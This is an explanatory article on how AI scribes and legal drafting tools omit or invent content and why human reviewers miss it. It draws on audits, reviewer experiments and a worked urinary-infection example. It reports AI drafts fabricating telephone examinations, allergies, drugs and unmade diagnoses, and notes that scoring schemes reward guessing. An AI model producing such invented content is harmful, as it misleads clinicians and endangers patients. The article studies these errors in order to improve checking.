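# Omissions and Plausible Fabrications in AI Drafts: Why Review Misses Them and What Checking Requires

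## What an AI draft is checked for

An AI draft is a document that an AI system writes for a professional to review and sign. Doctors receive drafts of clinical notes and summaries of patient records, and lawyers receive drafts of case summaries, contract analyses and court filings. Each draft must be true to its source, which may be a consultation, patient record, case file, contract or cited judgment. Checking a draft means comparing it with that source, mainly to see whether anything important is missing or the system made anything up.

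### The documents and who signs them

Clinical notes are the most familiar case. An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts a note from it, for example: "Sore throat for three days, no fever, tonsils red. Likely viral. Fluids and paracetamol." The physician then reviews, modifies and approves the note, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) report in *Beyond human ears* that roughly 30% of physician practices use such tools, and that over 7,000 physicians in one large health system used them in more than 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months.

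A case summary condenses a long file. A hospital doctor might read "moderate aortic stenosis, on warfarin, last scan in March" before meeting a patient, and a litigator might read "defence served in July; the two engineers disagree about the cause of the leak". Often nobody signs a summary, but the doctor or lawyer who acts on it is responsible for the result.

A contract analysis sets out an agreement's terms for a client deciding whether to sign it or buy the company bound by it. It might say, "The supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice. Liability may not exceed the previous year's fees." The advising lawyer sends it out under their own name or the firm's. A brief is a written argument to a court. A sentence in it such as "time runs from the discovery of the defect" comes with a citation to an earlier judgment and perhaps a quotation from it. A lawyer signs the brief and, by signing,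 takes on duties under professional rules.

### How a language model drafts, invents and omits

A language model writes these drafts by building text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how the texts in an enormous collection continue. To draft a note, the scribe software gives the model the transcript and some instructions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software adds one of the likely ones to the text, and the cycle repeats until the note is finished. Both the transcript and the training texts shape those probabilities. No step labels a phrase as coming from the transcript or from the general pattern of such notes, so both kinds of phrase are equally fluent.

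Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain fabrications statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers try to do well on give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

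The birthday argument fits a legal brief better than a clinical note, because a case citation recalled from training is the same kind of arbitrary fact, whereas the transcript of a consultation is available to the model as it writes. But models guess in both kinds of document when the source has a gap. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the most common type of invention was a filled-in redaction, where GPT-4 supplied a word, such as "headache", in place of one removed from the original record to protect the patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a census of notes from three commercial scribes, found the same kind of invention where names were inaudible. One product called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

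Omissions happen because a note is much shorter than the conversation it records. The model has to leave most of the conversation out, and sometimes it leaves out something the note needed. What it drops depends partly on its instructions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes for the same 25 consultations using different prompts. In one revision, they told the model to include, among other things, all important negative findings and a statement on drug allergies in every note. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. Several instructions changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Not every sensible-looking change helps. When the team had the model extract the facts from the transcript before writing, the notes had 47 major omissions.

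The layout of the note matters too. In the census by Fox and colleagues, all 53 findings classed as dropped working diagnoses came from a single product and appeared in both of its note templates. In one case, the doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note includes the advice for gastroenteritis without a diagnosis.

A model reviewing its own draft may not notice what it left out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models of that year an original text and a copy with lines removed. The models were far worse at naming the missing lines than at spotting inserted ones. The suggested reason is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens before it, has no token to weigh where a line is missing.

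### Omission, fabrication and commission error

An *omission* is something the document needs and the source establishes, but the draft leaves out. A *fabrication* is a statement, quotation or citation in the draft that has no basis in the source. *Commission error* is the broader term for any wrong content in the draft, whether the model invented it or altered something real. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis as "severe" where the record had "moderate". That is a commission error but hardly a fabrication, since the patient did have the disease.

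Most published studies use the word "hallucination", but its scope varies. Asgari and colleagues applied it to any note sentence that the transcript did not support. Of the 191 sentences they labelled this way, they classified only 82 as fabrications and another 56 as negations. A figure for "hallucinations" may therefore describe commission errors in general.

A single error can also look like both an omission and a commission. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a patient whose prawn allergy was recorded as "nil known". The record omits the allergy, but the study counted a commission error because the record contains a false statement that a reader can compare with what the patient said. A blank allergy field would have given the reader no statement to compare.

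**Omission and brevity.** Most of what a draft leaves out ought to be left out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) concede that a concise note can legitimately drop facts from the transcript. *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the related point that transcription requires fidelity, while deciding what a record can safely omit requires judgement. Omissions are usually judged by their consequences. Asgari and colleagues counted a missing sentence only if it was clinically relevant, and called the omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The same test applies to a contract analysis. A buyer of the company needs to know that a key customer may terminate its contract if ownership changes, but a manager who only wants the delivery dates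 does not.

People and models apply such a test inconsistently. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a written rubric it reached 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of details also differed. Checking for omissions works better when the reviewer decides beforehand what the document is for and what it must contain.

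Repetition also makes omissions harder to confirm. Of the facts that Fox and colleagues traced in their reference notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. A fact missing from the plan may still be in the history, so a reviewer has to look through the whole draft before calling it an omission. Its location can also matter, because a reader who goes straight to the allergy field will miss an allergy mentioned in passing under past illnesses.

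**Fabrication and fair inference.** A good note does more than repeat the patient's words. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software vendor Augnito's research team, sorts the statements in a note into five tiers. Three are acceptable: direct statements, paraphrases ("post-prandial pain" for pain after every meal), and reasonable inferences (a likely peptic ulcer in a patient who describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids). The unacceptable tiers are claims with no basis in the conversation and claims that contradict it.

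The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether reasonable inference is allowed. On the same 100 notes, an automated reviewer that rejected everything unstated gave an average rate of 35%, and one that allowed reasonable inference gave 9%, close to the 10% from human annotators. A vendor benefits from the lower figure, and the similar averages do not prove that the software and the annotators objected to the same statements. Still, under the stricter standard, a lot of ordinary medical writing clearly counts as hallucination.

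The person who signs an AI draft should check its inferences as a separate category. If the doctor never thought of an ulcer, "likely peptic ulcer" puts a judgement in the record that no clinician made, even if it is reasonable. The doctor can keep or delete it, but should notice it first. The signer should also check whether the draft sounds more certain than its source. Fox and colleagues found clinician-written notes in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Quotations in a brief must match the source word for word, because readers take quotation marks to mean the exact words.

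Reviewers also need to settle what counts as the source. The census by Fox and colleagues includes a note in which "yesterday" became "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". A scribe in a clinic legitimately knows the date of the appointment and could work out the day from it, but "mid-morning" would still need a basis.

### Two directions of checking

To find fabrications and other commission errors, a reviewer does a *support check*, comparing each statement in the draft with the source to see whether the source supports it. To find omissions, the reviewer does a *coverage check*, looking in the draft for each important fact from the source. Both checks are necessary, because a draft consisting of one true sentence would pass a support check, and a draft that copied the entire transcript and added an invented diagnosis would pass a coverage check.

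Asgari and colleagues checked notes in both directions. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then checked every transcript sentence for clinically relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The 450 pairs of notes and transcripts contained 12,999 note sentences and 49,590 transcript sentences, or about 29 and 110 per consultation.

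The work in a support check grows with the length of the draft, while the work in a coverage check grows with the length of the source. The difference is tolerable for a short consultation. For a five-page summary of a 2,000-page case file, however, a support check covers five pages of statements, while a full coverage check requires going through all 2,000 pages of the file.

A support check is quick when the statement is true and the reviewer knows where to look, but the reviewer may have to search the whole source to establish that a statement has no basis in it. A coverage check is more manageable with a fact list, though someone has to read the source and list what it establishes before looking at the draft. The reviewer can then check whether each fact appears in the draft. The lists that Fox and colleagues built from transcripts averaged between 25 and 33 core facts per consultation,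 depending on the set of consultations.

### A ten-line example

The following consultation is invented, but both errors in its draft note are modelled on real ones in the census by Fox and colleagues. In one telephone consultation in the census, the clinician says that an examination is impossible, but the note describes a rash under physical examination. In another, the patient answers a question about allergies, and the note records a prescription but omits the answer.

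A doctor speaks by telephone, on a Thursday, with a woman who has urinary symptoms.

1. She says that it has burned when she passes urine since Tuesday.
2. She is going to the toilet about once an hour.
3. The doctor asks about fever and back pain, and she has had neither.
4. She says that she is not pregnant.
5. The doctor asks about allergies, and she says that penicillin once gave her a rash all over.
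6. The only medicine she takes is the contraceptive pill.
7. The doctor tells her that it sounds like a simple bladder infection.
8. The doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days.
9. The doctor tells her to ring back the same day if she gets a fever or starts vomiting.
10. She says that she will collect the prescription on her way home from work.

The scribe drafts this note:

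- A. Two-day history of dysuria and urinary frequency.
- B. No fever or back pain. Not pregnant.
- C. Medication: contraceptive pill.
- D. On examination, abdomen soft, no loin tenderness.
- E. Impression: uncomplicated lower urinary tract infection.
- F. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days.
- G. To call back the same day if fever or vomiting develops.

In the support check, the reviewer starts from the note. Statement A is based on lines 1 and 2, because "dysuria" is the medical word for pain on passing urine and Tuesday to Thursday is two days. B is based on lines 3 and 4, and C on line 6. The reviewer finds no support for D, even after reading all ten lines, and remembers that the doctor was on the telephone and could not have touched the patient's abdomen, so D is a fabrication. E is a fair paraphrase of line 7, and F and G match lines 8 and 9. The reviewer has now checked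 every statement in the note, and none is based on line 5.

The coverage check starts from the consultation. The reviewer lists the facts in lines 1 to 9 and leaves out line 10, because nobody treating this patient needs to know when she collects her prescription. Eight of the nine lines have a counterpart in the note. The note omits line 5, the penicillin allergy. Nitrofurantoin is not a penicillin, so today's prescription is safe and the note is coherent without the allergy. The danger is that another clinician will later rely on this note and prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The reviewer does not reach statement D in this check, because no fact on the list corresponds to it.

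If the note had contained the words "no known drug allergies", losing the same fact would have produced a commission error, and either check would have caught it.

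## Why reading the draft alone misses these errors

In the bladder-infection example, the reviewer found the invented examination and the missing allergy by going back to the ten lines of the consultation. A busy reviewer may skip that step, read the note from top to bottom, correct whatever looks wrong and sign. Reading only the draft catches clumsy wording, contradictions and statements that no competent professional would believe. It is a poor way to find fabrications, because an invented detail usually looks like the true ones around it, or omissions, because the draft has no text about the missing fact.

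### An invented detail resembles the true ones

Language models tend to produce standard lines, such as "On examination, abdomen soft, no loin tenderness" in notes about urinary symptoms. A careful reader removes absurd inventions, like the patient named "Gemzar", so the ones that remain are mostly ordinary.

Many errors are also very small. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations in AI answers about heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 42.4% were wrong numeric thresholds, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10.2% were fabricated attributions. These were answers to questions, not drafts of notes, but readers face the same difficulty in both because a threshold of 55 looks as sound as a threshold of 50.

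A statement can also be reasonable in general and wrong for one patient. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, had a model suggest treatment plans for 20 incomplete eye-clinic notes. For a patient whose doctor planned to remove a tube in the operating theatre, the model suggested a return to the clinic in six months. Many eye-clinic notes end that way, and nothing in the sentence is wrong. The team worries that subtler errors of this sort could pass a first reading, although they did not test in this pilot whether doctors would notice them.

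Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how little a reader can learn from such text. Take a draft with 40 statements, one of them false. Before looking at the details, a reviewer should give each statement a 1 in 40 chance of being false, or 2.5%. Now suppose that 60% of true statements contain an exact figure, and that 60% of false ones do too. For a statement with an exact figure, the calculation is:

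P(false, given an exact figure) = (0.60 × 0.025) / (0.60 × 0.025 + 0.60 × 0.975) = 0.025

The 0.60 cancels out and the probability is still 2.5%. The same happens with any cue that is equally common in true and false statements, such as correct terminology, a confident tone or a citation in the proper format. Studying these features therefore doesn't help the reviewer find the false statement.

A comparison with the source is different because its result depends on whether the statement is true. Suppose that the comparison catches 95% of false statements and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, perhaps because the reviewer overlooks the supporting passage. Then:

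P(false, given a flag) = (0.95 × 0.025) / (0.95 × 0.025 + 0.02 × 0.975) ≈ 0.55

A thousand such drafts contain 40,000 statements, of which 1,000 are false. The check flags 950 of the false statements and 780 of the 39,000 true ones, so 950 of its 1,730 flags are correct. Of the 38,270 statements that pass, 50 are false, or about 1 in 765.

If 55% of flagged statements are false, nearly half the flags are wrong, so the reviewer should recheck each flagged statement before deleting it. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because true statements outnumber false ones by 39 to 1. If the check wrongly flagged 10% of true statements instead of 2%, a flagged statement would have only about a 20% chance of being false. Wrong flags were common in the cardiology study, where experts confirmed 59 of 160 flagged entries (37%) as hallucinations and attributed 75 to mistakes by the verifier.

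Professional experience provides better cues than tone or format. But if a doctor feels that "something is off" twice as often with false statements as with true ones, a statement that provokes the feeling still has less than a 5% chance of being false. The feeling can even mislead, because real patients have odd histories, while a model's inventions tend to be typical. A reviewer who checks only the surprising statements may therefore spend the time confirming true ones.

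The doctor who held the consultation can roughly check the draft against what they remember, but a lawyer reading a summary of a file they have never opened has no memory of the source to check it against.

### An omission leaves no text to question

A reviewer can ask whether any statement in a draft is true, but to notice an omission, the reviewer first has to think of what might be missing. Those ideas have to come from outside the draft, usually from a template or from memory.

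A template, written or remembered, lists what every document of a certain type should contain. A doctor who expects an allergies heading in every note will see that the bladder-infection note has none. A lawyer who expects a termination clause in every supply contract will notice an analysis that does not mention one. But a template covers only what patients or contracts have in common, so it has no heading for the detail that makes a particular case unusual. Suppose the woman on the telephone had also mentioned two similar infections since the summer. Repeated infections would usually lead a doctor to send a urine sample for culture. A note that left them out would still look complete, because it would have a history, a diagnosis, a prescription and advice on when to call back.

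The calculation for false statements also applies to omissions. A note that does not mention earlier infections reads the same whether the patient had none or the model dropped them. The silence is equally likely in both cases, so the reader cannot use it to tell them apart. Leaving something out is informative only where the writer must make an entry either way. If every note in a practice records an allergy or the words "no known allergies", a note with neither is visibly incomplete. However, the model may fill a compulsory field with a plausible "none", as happened in the record of the patient who was allergic to prawns.

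Fox and colleagues found some evidence that a fact can be missing from a clinical note without leaving a visible gap. To build a test set, they tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from clinical notes, and a panel of models checked each result. The panel accepted 71 of 126 attempts, judging that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. Most of the rejected notes either still contained the fact or no longer read naturally, so some omissions do leave a gap that an attentive reader might notice, such as a treatment with no stated reason.

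Only a reviewer who was there can remember the details that a template cannot supply, and even then not reliably. Fox and colleagues also used models to compare 53 clinician-written notes of mock consultations with the transcripts. They counted 1,030 discrepancies of all grades, of which 574 were missing facts. A concise note could properly leave out some of those facts. Still, a doctor who checks a draft against what they would have written may be comparing it with a note that also omits facts.

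### What reviewers caught in experiments

The most direct experiment on AI drafts, published by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, concerns messages to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area took part in a simulation. They read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed them.

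Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A third did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

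On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

The physicians had each patient's message next to the draft, and the child's symptoms were in the message. To catch that error, a physician had to read the message as if no draft existed, decide what the reply needed, and then check whether the draft included it. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention workload and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

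An experiment with mammograms suggests how strong that tendency can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though they could see the image the whole time. The system was simulated and suggested categories rather than prose, so the figures do not transfer directly to written drafts. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people more inclined to accept errors, but reports finding no study that tested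 this directly.

Having the source available is therefore not enough, and even readers who actively search it miss a lot. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, along with the source text, and asked them to highlight important source content that the summaries had left out and to edit the summaries. In 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

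That figure needs careful interpretation because a language model produced the answer key. The model used a single human-written summary as its reference for which source sentences were important, and it applied the label broadly. It marked 11.4% of source sentences as omissions in the consultation data and 48.6% in the hospital data, or roughly six per consultation and 56 per hospital stay. A hospital summary would not need all 56. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. Two clinicians who independently labelled a sample of the consultations had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The reviewer probably saw some of the "missed" facts and thought them unimportant. The study supports the claim that an open-ended search for missing content leaves much of it unfound, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians overlook half of the omissions that would harm a patient.

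The other 37 reviews offer slight evidence that reviewers need candidates. In them, software marked source sentences that it judged important and probably missing. The share of omissions that the clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, though with only three readers the rise could be chance. Together, the clinicians' and the software's marks covered 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer. The 79.0% figure measures only what was put in front of the reviewer, so it does not show that the final summaries were better.

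In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 radiologists on both kinds of error. The researchers planted 64 errors in 50 radiology reports from a Chinese hospital and mixed these with 50 error-free reports. The best reader, a senior radiologist, found 93.8% of the errors, and the worst, a resident, found 35.9%. Pooling the published counts for all 12 readers gives detection rates of 61.8% for omissions (89 of 144 chances) and 62.5% for wrongly inserted or substituted words (60 of 96).

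These were ordinary hospital reports, not AI drafts, and the omissions were facts missing from the "impression", the short summary of a radiology report's detailed findings. In a typical case, the findings described fluid in the sinuses but the impression read "normal study". The reader could find the missing fact a few lines higher on the same page, so this was close to a coverage check with a very short source. The radiologists also knew they were looking for errors, which may be one reason they caught a larger share than Biro's physicians did.

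| Study | Readers | What they could compare the text with | Omissions caught | False content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians, AI-drafted replies | The patient's message | About a quarter to a third | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians, AI summaries | The full source text | 50.4% without assistance | No rate reported |
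| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists, human-written reports with planted errors | The findings section of the same report | 61.8% | 62.5% |

### Whether people miss omissions more than false statements

Fox and colleagues found that language models used as checkers catch far fewer omissions than false statements. The little evidence available does not show the same gap in people, even though an omission leaves no text to question. Fox and colleagues interpret Biro's results as showing that people detect omissions and objective errors at roughly equal rates, and conclude that human reviewers do miss omissions, "but not selectively". They call the comparison only indicative, and they ran no human experiment themselves.

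Biro's study, with only four errors, is too small to settle the matter. Two of the errors were false content (the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice), and two were missing urgent warnings (in the drafts about the clot and the sick child). With only two examples of each kind, we can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effects of other differences between the messages. A more obvious spelling mistake or a less familiar emergency could have produced a different result.

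The sample of only 20 physicians also limits the findings. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each error, so five to seven succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 47% if five of 20 succeed, and about 18% to 57% if seven do. Intervals this wide could easily obscure a substantial difference between the rates for omissions and false statements.

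The study shows that practising physicians let serious errors of both kinds through. Even at the highest detection rate, 57%, more than two in five physicians would send the faulty message. The study cannot show that the AI drafts caused the misses, because all the physicians worked from drafts and it did not measure how often they made the same errors when writing their own replies.

Readers in these experiments could easily think of what might be missing, which is also a reason to expect roughly equal detection rates for omissions and false statements. Every primary care physician knows the warning signs of a blood clot or ketoacidosis, and the radiologists had the missing finding on the page. If the argument about missing text is right, the hardest omissions to catch are facts specific to one patient or contract and buried in a long source, but neither study compared omissions of that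 kind with false statements. High detection rates are unlikely for false statements, because they can closely resemble true ones. The published human detection rates that Fox and colleagues collected range from about 25% to 92%, and much of that spread reflects the difficulty of the task and whether the reader had the source.

Even if reviewers catch omissions and false statements equally well, more omissions may reach the final document because the drafts contain more of them. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI clinical notes, including a separate one by Biro's group, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 75 omissions and 25 false statements, and reviewers catch a third of each. The signed documents will then contain 50 omissions and about 17 false statements. Someone who later audits those documents could easily but wrongly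 conclude that reviewers are worse at spotting omissions.

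## How often AI clinical notes omit or invent information

The number of errors in a signed note depends on how many the draft contained and how many the reviewer caught. Audits of ambient scribes have found at least one error in just under a third to 70% of draft notes. The range is wide partly because the products differ and partly because the auditors counted different things. All the rates below describe drafts before a physician corrected them.

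### Audits by human reviewers

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into types. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per note, and 31 notes (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text accounted for 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's.

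Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared more products on fewer cases. Actors played eight consultations of about seven minutes each in a simulated clinic in Bristol, and the team gave the same recordings to seven scribes. They compared the notes with a transcript and classed 83.8% of the errors as omissions, 8.3% as factual inaccuracies, such as pain recorded in the wrong part of the body, and 7.8% as hallucinations. The median number of omissions per note ranged from one to six across products. The scribes most often left out the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven added a diagnosis that the clinician had not made, usually benign prostatic hyperplasia, a common enlargement of the prostate that could very plausibly have caused the symptoms.

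Four doctors rated the seriousness of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions were severe, meaning they had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. These percentages are consistent with 204 errors in total, 15 of them severe (nine omissions, three inaccuracies and three hallucinations). If those counts are right, the higher rate of severe errors among false statements is based on only six cases.

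Both audits used scripted or acted consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, April 2026) reports ratings from real practice. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to use a scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of their own notes and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misreported something that had come up in the visit, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Some notes had more than one of these problems, and 68% had no reported problem.

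In 19 notes (5.3%), the physician thought an error could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

These rates are probably too low. The physicians judged the drafts without systematically comparing them with a transcript, typically about four hours after the visit. An omission counted if the physician would have included the information in their own note. This test is sensible, but it misses facts the physician has forgotten. The team asked each physician to rate 20 notes, but the median physician rated 11, so the sample may not be typical.

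The scribe's vendor supplied figures on how much the physicians edited, although technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 notes. In the median note, the physician changed 9.0% of the words. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The amount of editing varied widely by physician, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

These figures do not show how carefully the physicians checked, because Taylor and colleagues did not report whether the edited notes were the ones with errors. If two thirds of drafts had no reportable problem, many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. A physician can also rewrite a third of a note for style and still miss an omitted allergy. Adding that allergy as "penicillin: rash" would change only about 1% of a 200-word note.

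### The August 2026 census

The scribes in those three audits date from 2024 and the start of 2025. For their census, Fox and colleagues tested versions from the summer of 2026. The census is a preprint, and its lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output. None of the tested products was Composo's own, but the company stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more evaluation. The team has released its prompts and findings but not the scribes' notes, because the products' terms restrict republication.

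The team put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which it calls A, B and C. The set contained 57 mock consultations between British clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios the team wrote. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different templates. B and C received audio and produced one each. One consultation is missing three notes (two from A and one from B), leaving 565 in total.

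Language models then looked for errors in two stages. In the first, a model went through every note 12 times, usually checking for one kind of failure at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. In the second, two models from different developers read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%).

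Different searches often turned up the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings amount to about 265 errors. Duplicates do not affect the 31.3%, since a note counts once however many findings it has.

To test the panel, a physician on the team reviewed 21 of the upheld findings and agreed with 20. An outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the team had also mixed in 13 unlabelled errors that the panel had rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine. The samples are too small to show whether the panel was too strict or whether people who are asked to check a flagged error tend to agree with it.

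The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

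Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls, presenting what the patient said as something the clinician had observed, as with the rash described earlier. This happened in ten consultations and accounted for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors. The team did not know how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone, so it could not calculate the rate of this error among telephone consultations.

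One failure did not fit any of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". A reviewer checking whether the transcript supported this statement could easily accept it if they searched for "thumb spica" and stopped at the first mention. Two products made this mistake, but only in this consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

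None of the scribes had access to a patient record. In many clinics, the software already has the patient's name and sex and the appointment date, so a scribe would not need to guess them. When Fox and colleagues set aside invented names and sexes, the share of notes with a verified failure fell to 27.3%. It fell to 24.8% when they also set aside calendar dates that a scribe had produced from words like "yesterday". Of the 177 faulty notes, 37 had only these errors. The rate for a scribe connected to patient records could be higher or lower than 24.8%, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and might prevent others.

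The overall rate also depends on which consultations the team chose. Verified failures appeared in 43.4% of the notes from the British mock consultations, 28.3% of those from the American visits and about 17% of those from the team's own scenarios. Rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the comparison is not fair because Scribe A, which had the lowest rate, was the only one given a transcript instead of audio.

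### Why the published rates disagree

Fox and colleagues tested how far a rate depends on the reviewer's standard. They had the stricter of the panel's two models review the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The original instruction was to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible, or when in doubt. The new one was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of proposed errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

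| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model alone | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Two vendors could therefore report errors in 28% and 97% of the same set of notes. Neither figure is the true rate, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error. The lenient standard is arguably closer to a physician's task when signing a note, but many of the errors it includes are harmless. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading when using the strict instruction, while the model upheld 88.5% when using the lenient one.

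Measured error rates can depend on who or what reviews the notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI notes, while unassisted clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Scales that rate overall quality can give even more favorable results. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) scored six scribes from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent). All six produced good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors.

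Published rates also differ in whether they are shares of errors or shares of notes. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported 142 problems, of which 64 were omissions. Omissions therefore made up 45% of the errors but affected 18% of the notes. Reviewers can use the first figure to judge what kind of error they are likely to find and the second to judge how often to expect an omission. Omissions can make up a larger share of errors even when a scribe improves. If the vendor had eliminated all 41 hallucinations, omissions would have risen from 45% to 63% of the remaining errors, although the drafts would have contained the same number of omissions.

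Error rates look even smaller when counted per sentence. Asgari and colleagues, whose results Fox and colleagues quote, found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. At about 29 sentences per note and 110 per transcript, that is roughly 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per consultation.

| Audit | Draft notes | Notes with any error | Omissions as a share of errors | Notes with an omission |
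|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44 | 70% | 83% and 54% (two products) | Not reported |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Not reported | 83.8% | Not reported |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | 32% | 45% | 18% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | 31.3% | 23.1% | 15.4% |

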